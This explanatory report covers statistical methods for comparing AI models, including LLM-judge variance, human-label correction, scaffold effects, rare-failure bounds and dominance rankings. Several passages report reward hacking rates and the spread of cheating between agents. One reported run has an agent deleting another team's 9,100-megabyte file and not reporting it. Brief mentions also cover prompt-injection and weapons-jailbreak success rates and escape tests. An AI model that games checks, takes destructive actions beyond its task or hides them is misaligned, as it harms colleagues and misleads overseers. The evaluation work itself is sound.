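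Averaging over judges and prompts can also make the verdicts more accurate. On 4,676 contests from Chatbot Arena, a single judge that rated answers from 1 to 5 agreed with the human vote 67.0% of the time, while the average over three judges and five prompts agreed 72.5% of the time. When judges picked the better answer directly, averaging raised agreement less, from 68.3% to 69.6%. Averaging also reduces how much a developer can gain by submitting many versions of a model.

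### Is the judge a sample or part of the definition?

The claim that naive errors are far too small assumes that the judge is one of many the evaluator could have used. A claim only that "judge J passes more of A's answers than of B's" has no error from the choice of judge, just as a claim about the fixed items of one benchmark has no data noise. Messing's intervals allow for new judges and prompts, so they were too wide in simulations where the target was the average verdict of a fixed panel, and contained the target 99% to 100% of the time.

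Most people want to know whether a leave assistant's answers are right, not how judge J scores them. If the judge is always the same, its mistakes bias the result, and the standard error doesn't include that bias. A company that uses a single judge therefore has to check its scores against people's judgments. Averaging over several judges at least shows how much they disagree.

Three judges also provide little information about judges in general. If strictness follows a bell curve, a 95% interval for its standard deviation from three judges runs from about half to six times the estimate. The AILuminate shares are good evidence that judges matter a great deal on that test, but the 43.8% could easily change with a different panel.

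### Errors that change which model wins

A judge that is equally strict with both models lowers both scores but doesn't change the gap between them. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on generalizability theory, separates errors that shift all scores alike from errors that change their order. Only errors that change the order matter when comparing two models.

In *CyclicJudge* (2026), the variance between judges for a Claude model on MT-Bench was 0.427, slightly more than the 0.393 between test questions. The variance between judges corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.65 points, while the average scores of the Claude, GPT and Gemini models were within 0.14 points of each other. If each model had a different judge, their ranking would mean very little. Using the same judge for every model cancels out the strictness that the judge applies equally to all of them. It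 doesn't cancel the model×judge interaction, which is how much harsher a judge is on one model than on another.

Messing's formula doesn't include this interaction, so the AILuminate shares describe uncertainty about how safe the answers are overall better than uncertainty about which model is safer. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured it directly with 350,000 judgments. The main experiment gave nine judges the answers of 42 systems, made from 14 models with three prompt settings each, and had them score every answer three times from 0 to 5. The quantity of interest is the share of variance in average scores that reflects real differences between systems. With one judge and an unlimited number of items, it can't exceed

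$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{system}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{system}} + \sigma^2_{\text{system×judge}}}$$

This ceiling depends on how the judges score and on which judges take part:

| Scoring method | Judges | Ceiling with one judge |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench questions, general 0–5 scale | all nine | 0.60 |
| MT-Bench questions, general 0–5 scale | six current models | 0.80 |
| MT-Bench questions, their own instructions, 1–10 scale and reference answers | eight | 0.80 |
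| Choosing the better of two answers | four | 0.99 |

The nine judges included a deliberately weak model, an old one and a duplicate. Removing these three raised the ceiling on MT-Bench from 0.60 to 0.80. To reach a share of 0.8 with 30 items, an evaluator needs 25 judges like the original nine, but only five like the remaining six. A statement about how reliable "LLM judges" are therefore means little unless it names the judges.

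Clearer grading instructions helped about as much as better judges and added no cost per call. On matched material, switching to MT-Bench's own instructions and reference answers reduced the number of judges needed from 18 to 3.

The figure of 0.99 for choosing between two answers comes from a small experiment with systems that were easy to tell apart, since their win rates against a common opponent ranged from 10% to 87%. When two systems are close, one judge and 805 items can only detect a gap of 9.8 percentage points or more, while the median improvement in 53 published comparisons was 7.0. Nearly 90% of the error variance at 805 items comes from judges disagreeing about systems, although Anand attributes the problem to the small number of items. Putting the study's own variance figures into its formula gives a limit of about 9.2 points for one judge even with unlimited items. A second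 judge lowers the detectable gap to 7.1 points.

### Order, length and model family

Averaging over judges removes errors that differ between judges, but not biases that they share. In Anand's experiment with pairs of answers, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. If every system appeared first against the same opponent, a constant advantage would cancel when comparing the systems. But this advantage varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points, and reached 25 points for one of them.

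Running each comparison in both orders and averaging the results corrects for the effect of order, but doubles the number of judge calls. In Anand's audit of published papers that compared systems with an LLM judge, only about 16% controlled the order.

A judge has length bias if it gives longer answers higher grades even when they are no better. Length bias is harder to measure than order bias because changing an answer's length requires rewriting it. One test is to pad some answers with harmless repetition and see whether their scores rise. Another is to take the style control that LMSYS built for human votes and apply it to the judge's choices. As on Arena, this can also remove credit for useful detail.

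A judge may favor its own model family, for example when an OpenAI model grades an OpenAI model against one from Anthropic. A high score from a related judge does not prove bias, since the answer may be better. Proving bias requires human labels that show the judge accepts more wrong answers from its own family than from others, or rejects fewer right ones.

Anand found that open-weight judges from different families disagreed about twice as much as judges from the same family, so five judges from one company are less independent than they look. But families can differ in taste in many ways, so the disagreement doesn't show that each family favors its own models. It's sensible to include at least one judge unrelated to either model being compared and check whether the two models still rank in the same order.

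*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) recommends checking a judge's consistency before comparing its judgments with people's. One of its measures is how much the judge's underlying estimates of quality vary when someone rewords the judge's prompt. The paper considers variation below 10% acceptable, but a judge can meet that threshold and still be consistently wrong.

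### Correcting the judge with human labels

If people check some of the answers, an evaluator can estimate the judge's errors and correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does this with two figures that are familiar from medical testing. When the judge's task is to flag failures, its sensitivity $q_1$ is the share of true failures that it flags, and its specificity $q_0$ is the share of good answers that it leaves alone. If a model's true failure rate is *θ*, the judge will flag a share

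$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

of its answers. The first part is correct flags and the second is false alarms. Solving for the true rate gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose the judge flags 10% of model A's answers and 8% of model B's, and catches 90% of true failures for both. If its specificity is 95% for both, the order stays the same. But if its specificity for B is 98%, the order reverses:

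| Model | Flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | 95% | 5.9% |
| B, same specificity as A | 8% | 90% | 95% | 3.5% |
| B, higher specificity | 8% | 90% | 98% | 6.8% |

Nearly half of A's flags are false alarms. This could happen if A paraphrases the leave policy and B copies its wording, because the judge may then mistake some of A's correct paraphrases for errors. The two models tie when the judge's specificity for B is about 97.1%, so a difference of roughly two points in how often the judge passes good answers is enough to change the winner.

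Specificity matters so much here because most answers are good. For model A, a one-point error in the specificity changes the estimated failure rate by about 1.1 points, while a one-point error in the sensitivity changes it by less than 0.1. When failures are rare, a judge's false alarms can distort a comparison more than the failures it misses, although people who check a judge often concentrate on the misses.

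The correction also adds uncertainty, since the sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. If *n* is the number of answers that the judge grades, and people have labeled a separate set of $m_0$ good answers and $m_1$ failures, the standard error is approximately

$$\frac{1}{q_0+q_1-1}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2 q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \frac{\theta^2 q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}$$

Suppose the judge grades 1,000 of A's answers, and people label another 250 chosen at random, which include about 15 failures. The standard error is then 2.0 points, so the 95% interval for A's failure rate runs from about 2% to 10%. Having the judge grade a million answers would lower the standard error only to 1.7 points, because the remaining error comes from the human labels. With 250 labels for each model, the company couldn't reliably tell a specificity of 95% from one of 98%, so it couldn't say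 which of the two rows for B is right.

Prediction-powered inference uses the same labels in a different way. It starts with the judge's average and adds the average difference between human and judge on the labeled answers:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{judge}_i + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\text{human}_j - \text{judge}_j\right)$$

where *m* is the number of labeled answers, and both the judge and the human score a failure as 1 and a good answer as 0. If the judge flags 25 of the 250 labeled answers and people find 15 failures, the correction is −10/250, or −4 points, and A's estimated failure rate is 10% − 4% = 6%. No separate estimate of sensitivity or specificity is necessary.

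The evaluator can also give the judge less weight by multiplying its verdicts in both sums by a number *λ* between 0 and 1. A *λ* of 0 ignores the judge and uses only the human labels. For model A, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 0.9 points, but about 4 points too high on average |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | 2.0 points |
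| Prediction-powered, full weight | 1.7 points |
| 250 human labels alone | 1.5 points |
| Prediction-powered, best weight (*λ* ≈ 0.42) | 1.2 points |

In this example, correcting the judge by sensitivity and specificity gives a worse estimate than using only the human labels. The judge has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, but because only 6% of answers are failures, it raises almost as many false alarms as correct flags. With the best weight, its verdicts still reduce the standard error from 1.5 to 1.2 points, which would otherwise take about 140 more human labels.

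One advantage of the sensitivity and specificity formula is that the labeled answers can contain a higher proportion of failures than the test, which helps if true failures are hard to find. Basic prediction-powered inference needs a random sample of the answers under test. Neither method works if people label only the answers that the judge flagged, because they won't find the failures that the judge missed.

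To compare models A and B, the evaluator can apply prediction-powered inference to the difference between their scores on each item, so that any strictness the judge applies equally to both cancels out. People should label both models' answers to the same questions without seeing which model wrote them. This assumes that the human labels are right. If the labelers don't know the leave policy, their mistakes will carry over into the corrected result.

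### Tools, token budgets and scaffolds

Even with a perfect judge, a comparison is unfair if one model had better test conditions. The clearest example is the harness, or scaffold, which is the program that gives an agent's model instructions, provides its tools and controls when it is called again. Messing reanalyzed 22,198 attempts at the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, by 17 models under six harnesses. Some harnesses suited some models better than others, and this effect had a standard deviation of 3.5 points.

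When two models run under one harness, this mismatch adds √2 × 3.5, or about 4.9 points, to the standard error of the gap between them, and running more tasks doesn't reduce that amount. The leaderboard's own intervals, which count only variation between repeated runs, separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighboring models, while Messing's wider intervals overlapped for all 16. As with judges, the mismatch is an error only if the claim covers harnesses in general. A company that plans to keep its current harness can treat it as fixed.

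Giving every model the same token limit can still be unfair. A token is a piece of a word, and models that reason at length before answering may use thousands of them. If the limit is 1,000 and model A usually needs 600 while B needs 1,500, many of B's replies will stop before the answer and count as wrong. The limit can also affect judges. In Anand's study, some reasoning models returned empty grades because the limit left room only for a score. Reporting how many replies each model failed to finish shows how often this happened.

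Models usually give better answers when they reason more, but this costs more, so which model wins can depend on the budget. At 2 cents per question, model A might get 88% right and model B 84%. At 10 cents, B might get 90% right while A stays at 88%.

The main rule in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group that represents nine countries and the European Union, is that grading should always be the same for every model. How the models produce their answers can differ if the purpose requires it. A prompt that doesn't suit a model reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. Applied to the choices above, this gives two kinds of fair test:

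| Part of the setup | Which model works better in our system? | Which model can do more? |
|---|---|---|
| Items, judge and grading instructions | same | same |
| Prompt | same, preferably several wordings | tuned for each model with equal effort |
| Tools and data | those of the system | same access for both |
| Reasoning effort and token limit | the planned settings | same spending limit, or each at its highest |
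| Scaffold | the company's own | the best available for each |

Models need equal prompt tuning because a team that tries twenty prompts for its favorite model and one for the rival gives the favorite an advantage. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also recommends tuning prompts on different items from those in the final test. It suggests 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test as a starting point, but says the absolute number of items matters more than the percentage. In the 500-item comparison of A and B, that split would leave only 100 to 150 items for the final test and raise the paired standard error from 2.0 points to between 3.6 and 4.5. A company that needs a more precise result may do better to tune on a few dozen items.

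The guidance lists other differences that are easy to miss. Two providers may serve the same model with different context lengths or numerical precision. Safety filters may be on for one model and off for another. Internet access can let a model look up the benchmark's answers, so the guidance advises turning it off unless the task needs it. A gateway that stores old replies can also make repeated runs look identical. This happened to 99.8% of the repeated judgments in Anand's study before the mistake was found.

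### NIST AI 800-2 and reporting

NIST AI 800-2 is the most detailed American guidance on reporting such tests, and its practices are voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it as an initial public draft in January 2026 and invited comments until March 31. It does not appear to be final, since the international guidance, completed in July, still links to the draft, and the news list on NIST's website showed no final version in early December.

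The NIST AI 800-2 draft covers defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from the group behind the agent reliability study, the draft's three practices for analysis and reporting are to state the statistical uncertainty, share details and data, and qualify claims. The draft suggests publishing item-level results alongside averages, which would let outsiders make paired comparisons. It also describes releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice.

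The draft's section on uncertainty covers prediction noise and data noise, and acknowledges that an analysis may not account for prompt format or the task environment. An evaluator could therefore follow the draft and still publish an interval that ignores most of the variance Messing found on AILuminate. Readers wouldn't know this unless the report listed the sources of variance the interval covers. Princeton University went further and proposed making repeated runs and deliberate changes to prompts and environments standard parts of a test. It also wanted reports to warn that a single run doesn't establish that a model can do something reliably.

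For a test with an LLM judge, a reader also needs the judge's exact version, its instructions and scale, the order in which it saw the answers, and how often it agreed with people on each model's answers. Of the published papers in Anand's audit, 91% named the judge model, but only 39% gave its version, 46% reported any uncertainty and 20% said whether they had repeated the evaluation.

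## How can models be compared on rare failures and on several risks at once?

The comparisons so far mostly concerned failures that occur several times per hundred questions. Some failures are much rarer and do more damage, such as an agent deleting a colleague's files or sending one customer's data to another. A test of ordinary size may produce none of these failures, even if the model would cause hundreds a year at a large company.

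### What a clean record proves

Suppose a model completes *n* independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model has no failures in *n* runs, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 runs without a failure, the bound is about 1%, and showing that a model fails less than once in 10,000 runs takes 30,000 runs without a failure. A single failure in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%. The bound is one-sided, so it is a little lower than the top of a two-sided 95% interval, which would be 3.7/*n* with no failures.

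Finding no failures in testing is weak evidence for ranking models. A model that fails 0.5% of the time has a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, so two models with no observed failures may have quite different failure rates.

The rule also assumes that the runs are independent. If the 300 runs are ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and the model either always or never fails a given task, they count as only 30 independent runs and the bound is about 10%.

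Undetected failures also weaken the evidence. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used a language model to search agents' records for cheating. It treats the rates it found as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. NIST gives a similar warning about its search of old test logs. If a monitor catches a share *q* of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after *n* runs with no detected failure becomes 3/(*nq*). If the monitor catches 80% of failures, 300 such runs give an upper bound of 1.25%.

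### Telling two small rates apart

Comparing two models takes far more runs than checking one. For independent runs, the usual formula for 80% power at the 5% level gives the number needed per model:

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

| Failure rates | Runs per model |
|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 430 |
| 5% and 2.5% | 900 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 47,000 |

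In every row, the two models together produce about 65 to 70 failures. The comparison depends on the number of failures, and rare failures take longer to collect.

Pairing helps only if the models fail on the same items. Suppose model A fails on 1% of items and model B on 0.5%. If they never fail on the same item, pairing barely reduces the number of items needed to detect the difference. If A also fails on every item that B fails on, about 1,600 items are enough.

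### Why stress tests don't give the rate in normal use

Few companies can carry out 4,700 carefully checked runs per model, so testers look for failures where they expect them. They write tasks with tempting shortcuts, or have people attack the model. If a model fails 20% of the time when a customer pushes for a forbidden refund, 50 such conversations will produce about ten failures. If customers do this in only one of every 1,000 ordinary conversations, finding ten failures in ordinary traffic would take about 50,000 conversations.

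To convert stress-test results into a rate for normal use, we need to know how common each situation is. If situation *k* makes up a share $w_k$ of use and the model fails in it at a rate $p_k$, the overall rate is

$$p = \sum_k w_k\, p_k$$

Which model is better can depend on how common each type of conversation is. Suppose model C fails in 20% of refund disputes and 0.1% of other conversations, while model D fails in 10% and 1%. D does better on a stress test made up of disputes. But if disputes are 1% of real conversations, C fails in 0.3% of all conversations and D in 1.1%. D is better overall only if disputes make up more than about 8% of conversations.

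Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023) found a similar result in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* when they asked five older models to continue about 10,000 toxic texts and 10,000 harmless ones. MosaicML's MPT 30b was the least toxic model on the toxic texts, but Llama 2 7b was the least toxic on the harmless ones.

Failure rates also depend on details that a tester may not think of varying. Several studies have found this for reward hacking, which is passing an automatic check by cheating instead of doing the task. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), from the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the instructions listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, although a stricter prompt increased cheating in four models. An earlier NIST audit found cheating in only 0.3%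 of logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions, so a low rate on easy tasks may not hold on harder ones.

Agents that work together can also behave differently from agents tested alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, most cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did if the cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Failures in such a group aren't independent, so the rule of three doesn't hold if each agent is counted as a separate run.

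Replaying past usage can make a test more like normal use. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) forecasts misaligned behavior by simulating deployment with internal traffic from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

User reports describe failures in real use but don't show how often they happen. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving agents, 3.4% of which an automatic classifier rated severe. Nobody knows how many agent runs these reports come from, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate or to compare a popular model fairly with an obscure one. They are still useful for choosing what to test.

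### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

The most current public comparison of this kind is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched at the beginning of December 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks, including one that tests 20 models for reward hacking. A model's score on that benchmark is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that each variant was run five times. In one run, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

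| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The large gaps are well beyond chance. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, far below Grok 4.7's 50.9%. The order at the top is less certain. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% lies just below that interval, but Astra's rate is also uncertain, and comparing 20 models requires a correction for the number of pairs. The averages alone therefore don't show that Astra cheats less than Opus 5.5. A paired analysis might show whether it does, because all the models faced the same scenarios, but 11 environments are few for estimating a clustered standard error.

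An average over scenarios also doesn't show which scenarios the cheating occurs in. Astra would score 0.8% if it cheated in 20% of runs of one scenario and never in the other 24, or if it cheated in 0.8% of runs of every scenario. A company whose work resembles that one scenario would see much more cheating in the first case.

Gray Swan describes the tasks as ordinary, but it wrote the scenarios and weights them equally. The figures are therefore good evidence about which models take shortcuts in tests like these, but they don't estimate how often a model will cheat in a company's daily work. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, which also prevents outsiders from checking them. According to Faisal, Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

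Gray Swan's attack figures need the same care. In one set of results from its public contests, where people try to get models to break their rules, 2.8% of 5.7 million messages to 26 models succeeded. All the successes came from 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, so the 2.8% mostly reflects what roughly a quarter of the attackers could do. It is very weak evidence of how often a model misbehaves with someone who isn't trying to break it.

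The risk also depends on how many times an attacker tries. The tracker lists a 1.4% chance that one attempt gets GPT-6.2 Astra to help with chemical weapons, compared with 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 13% chance of succeeding at least once with Astra and a 44% chance with Neon. Real attackers learn from their failures, so the true figures could be higher.

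### Weighted averages, thresholds and Pareto dominance

A failure rate leaves out how bad the failures are. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as measuring both how likely a model is to contribute to harm and how severe that harm would be. A model can do well on one of these and badly on the other. Take two invented models:

| Model | Failure rate | Severity of each failure | Mean harm per run |
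|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 1 | 0.01 × 1 = 0.010 |
| B | 5% | 0.25 | 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125 |

A has the lower mean harm, and B has the milder worst case.

Pareto dominance is the least controversial way to compare models on several criteria. One model Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. On the tracker, GPT-6.2 Astra has lower rates than Gemini 4 Neon for cheating (0.8% against 8.0%), help with chemical weapons (1.4% against 5.7%) and help with biological weapons (2.9% against 6.2%). If these rates are exact, Astra is better for anyone who cares only about these three criteria, however they weight them. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A fails less often but B's failures are less severe. This happens more often as the number of criteria grows.

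A minimum threshold removes any model that does too badly on one criterion, whatever its other strengths. "No failure more severe than 0.5" rules out A, and "failures in at most 2% of runs" rules out B, so a buyer who sets both has no model left. Thresholds suit harms that nothing else can make up for, but under a 2% limit, a model that fails in 1.9% of runs is accepted and one that fails in 2.1% is rejected. The buyer also has to allow for chance. A model with 2 failures in 200 runs has a measured rate of 1%, but its 95% upper bound is about 3%, so the result isn't enough to show that the model meets a 2% limit.

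A weighted average always ranks the models, but the ranking depends on the units. Suppose a buyer averages the failure rate and the severity, with lower scores being better. If the failure rates are written as 0.01 for A and 0.05 for B, B ranks first unless the failure rate gets more than 95% of the weight, because the severities are much further apart than the rates. If the buyer rescales the rates so that 5% counts as 1, A ranks first once the failure rate gets more than 48% of the weight.

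Mean harm avoids this problem because it multiplies the rate by the severity, but it still depends on the severity scale. If the buyer scores B's failures at 0.2 instead of 0.25, the two models tie. A is better if one of its failures is less bad than five of B's, and people may reasonably disagree about that.

### Stochastic dominance

Stochastic dominance, an idea from economics and finance, compares whole distributions of outcomes instead of averages. First-order dominance requires that, for every level of harm, one model is no more likely than the other to exceed it. Anyone who prefers less harm to more would then choose that model. Second-order dominance is easier to meet. It requires that one model's average harm is no higher than the other's in the worst 1% of runs, the worst 2% and so on up to all runs. Anyone who is also risk-averse, meaning that they prefer a certain amount of harm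 to a gamble with the same average, would then choose that model.

| | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of any harm | 1% | 5% | A |
| Chance of harm above 0.25 | 1% | 0% | B |
| Mean harm in the worst 1% of runs | 1 | 0.25 | B |
| Mean harm in the worst 4% of runs | 0.25 | 0.25 | tie |
| Mean harm in the worst 10% of runs | 0.10 | 0.125 | A |
| Mean harm in all runs | 0.010 | 0.0125 | A |

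Neither A nor B dominates the other in either sense. People who all dislike risk can still prefer different models, depending on how much they care about the worst few percent of runs.

Researchers had already used first-order tests to compare language software when Nitsure and colleagues brought second-order dominance to language models. Since strict dominance is rare in real data, they measure how far a model is from it. Write $Q_A(t)$ for A's score at percentile *t*, counted from its worst run, where the score is minus the harm. The violation ratio for "A dominates B" is

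$$\varepsilon_{A \succ B} = \frac{\int_0^1 \big(Q_B(t) - Q_A(t)\big)_+^2\,dt}{\int_0^1 \big(Q_B(t) - Q_A(t)\big)^2\,dt}$$

The plus sign means that the numerator counts only the percentiles where B does better. A ratio of 0 means that A dominates, and a ratio of 1 means that B does. The second-order ratio replaces each $Q$ with its running total from the worst run upwards. With only two models, the relative version of the test picks the one whose ratio is below one half.

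For A and B, the two ratios pick different winners:

| Ratio | A over B | B over A | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 0.69 | 0.31 | B |
| Second-order | 0.11 | 0.89 | A |

The first-order ratio squares the gap at each percentile, so A's single severe failure outweighs B's extra mild ones. The second-order ratio is meant to reflect risk aversion, yet it favors A despite its worse failures, because A's running total is better at every percentile above the fourth. A near-zero ratio would be strong evidence for one model, but a ratio of 0.11 does not mean that every risk-averse buyer should choose A. The theory behind the significance tests also assumes smoothly distributed scores, so it does not cover cases like this one, where most runs cause no harm.

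The approach is still an improvement on the mean win rate, which some leaderboards use to combine results. The mean win rate measures how often a model scores better than its rivals, but not by how much. If A and B fail independently, A does better in 5% of paired runs and B in 1%, and these figures would not change if A's failures were a thousand times worse. In a test of 12 older models on following instructions, Nitsure and colleagues found that Flan-T5 came sixth by mean win rate but close to last by the other methods, because its worst answers were very bad.

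To handle several metrics, they first turn each score into a percentile among all the answers from all the models, then take a weighted geometric mean:

$$R = \exp\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i \log F_i\Big)$$

where $F_i$ is the answer's percentile on metric *i* and $\lambda_i$ is the weight of that metric. Percentiles solve the problem of units, and the geometric mean penalizes uneven results. With equal weights, an answer at 0.9 on one metric and 0.1 on another gets 0.3, while an answer at 0.5 on both gets 0.5. But percentiles depend on which models are in the comparison, so adding a new model can change the order of two existing ones.

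This method combines the metrics as if they were unrelated, but whether failures coincide can matter a great deal. If 2% of a model's answers are toxic and 2% are wrong, between 2% and 4% of its answers have a fault, depending on the overlap. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) therefore tests all the metrics together. In this version, model A dominates model B if we can pair their results so that A's is at least as good on every metric in every pair. Finding the best pairing is an optimal transport problem, the problem of turning one distribution into another with the smallest total penalty.

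Exact optimal transport needs far more data as the number of metrics grows, so the group uses a smoothed version that is faster to compute and needs fewer samples. On the same 12 models, with nine metrics and up to 5,000 questions, this version produced a ranking closer to one based on ChatGPT's grades than the single-score methods did. This is modest evidence for the method, since ChatGPT is an LLM judge with its own biases.

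### Do the dimensions really diverge?

Early evidence from compressed models suggests that the safest model on one measure is not usually the safest on all of them, so the choice of comparison method matters. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) applied five compression methods to three models and tested eight dimensions of trustworthiness. Storing a model's numbers in 4 bits largely preserved its trustworthiness, and moderate compression of this kind improved some dimensions, such as ethics and fairness. Storing them in 3 bits reduced trustworthiness considerably, as did pruning, which removed half of a model's connections. Scores on ordinary tasks did not reveal this loss.

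The tracker shows the same for current models. Gray Swan also tests indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the launch, gives the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds. Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, at 2.3% and 2.5%, closely followed by the Claude models. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 64.7% and 94.3%.

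The Gemini 4 models, which did best at resisting prompt injection, cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, far more often than GPT-6.2 Astra. A company whose agents read e-mail from strangers may prefer Gemini 4 Carbon, and one whose agents work unsupervised on internal code may prefer Astra. The open-weight models, however, did poorly on both tests.

### One trust score or several?

Nitsure and colleagues argue that a single score is critical for interpreting and communicating results. Few buyers can weigh 17 benchmarks in their heads, and those who try will give some more weight than others without saying so. A published formula at least lets others see the weights and object to them. A single score also requires only one statistical test per pair of models instead of 17, each of which could produce a false positive.

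The main objection to a single score is that good results on one risk can cancel out bad results on another. A model could make up for helping more often with biological weapons by flattering users a little less. The measurements also have no common unit. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scores 17.0% for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, and 30.7% for dark patterns, which are manipulative design tricks. Neither figure can be added in any obvious way to the chance that an attack succeeds. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests for self-replication with scenarios in which an agent tries to escape, and for uncontrolled AI research by studying how agents change as they expand their own memory and tools. It is hard to say how many points on one test are worth a point on the other. Weights that suit a hospital may also be wrong for a software company.

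The objection is strongest for a universal score that someone else has calculated. A company choosing for one task can set thresholds for the harms it will not accept, check that the upper bounds meet them, and then weight the remaining risks. As with the penalty for wrong answers about leave, the weights don't have to be exact. The company can choose B if everyone involved agrees that one of A's failures is worse than five of B's.

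## Does the result hold on a user's own task and after a model is updated?

A company that finds a public comparison of two models must work out whether the result applies to its own questions and whether it will still apply next month. An interval for generalized accuracy covers new items only if they come from the same population as the test items. Even then, the result may not hold if the test items were in a model's training data or if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

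### A different mix of items

Benchmarks often cover only part of the range of difficulty that users encounter. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) rated 19,535 benchmark items by how much they demand of a model, on scales from 0 to 5. No item reached level 5 on any scale, and few reached level 4. Every item required some language ability, but 97% required it only at the two lowest levels. Such items are a poor test of how a model handles a long, muddled e-mail containing three questions.

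Even when a benchmark has the right kinds of items, their proportions can decide which model wins. In this invented example, model A is better on easy items and model B on hard ones:

| Model | Easy items | Hard items | Public test (50% easy) | Company's questions (90% easy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 50% | 73% | 91.4% |
| B | 90% | 70% | 80% | 88.0% |

B scores 7 points higher than A on the public test, but the company should choose A if it cares only about accuracy. The two models tie when about 77% of the items are easy.

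The company can correct for this with the same weighted sum that turned stress-test results into a rate for normal use. The company needs item-level results from the public test and a sample of its own questions sorted by type, but it doesn't need graded answers to those questions. Reweighting works only if a model does equally well on the public items and the company's items of the same type. If "hard" means a difficult algebra problem in the public test but two conflicting paragraphs of leave policy at the company, the weights don't help. Reweighting also can't make up for a type of question that the public test leaves out.

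Reweighting also costs precision. If item *i* gets weight $v_i$, and the weights add up to 1, the test is worth roughly as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i v_i^2}$$

equally weighted items. Suppose only 25 of 500 public items are easy. To represent the company's questions, those 25 must carry 90% of the weight, and the 500 items are worth only about 31.

### Test items in the training data

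A model trained on the test items can score well by recalling the answers, a problem known as contamination. If model A can solve 70% of such problems without having seen them but has memorized the answers to a fifth of the test, it will score 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 100% = 76%. A 6-point lead over a model that hasn't seen the items may therefore come entirely from memorization.

Developers take this risk seriously. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen old flaws in training, OpenAI built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. That precaution shows that contamination was plausible, but it doesn't show how much contamination raised the score. A lower score on the recent flaws wouldn't establish the size of that effect either, since they may be harder. It is more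 informative if one model's score drops much more than another's on the same recent flaws.

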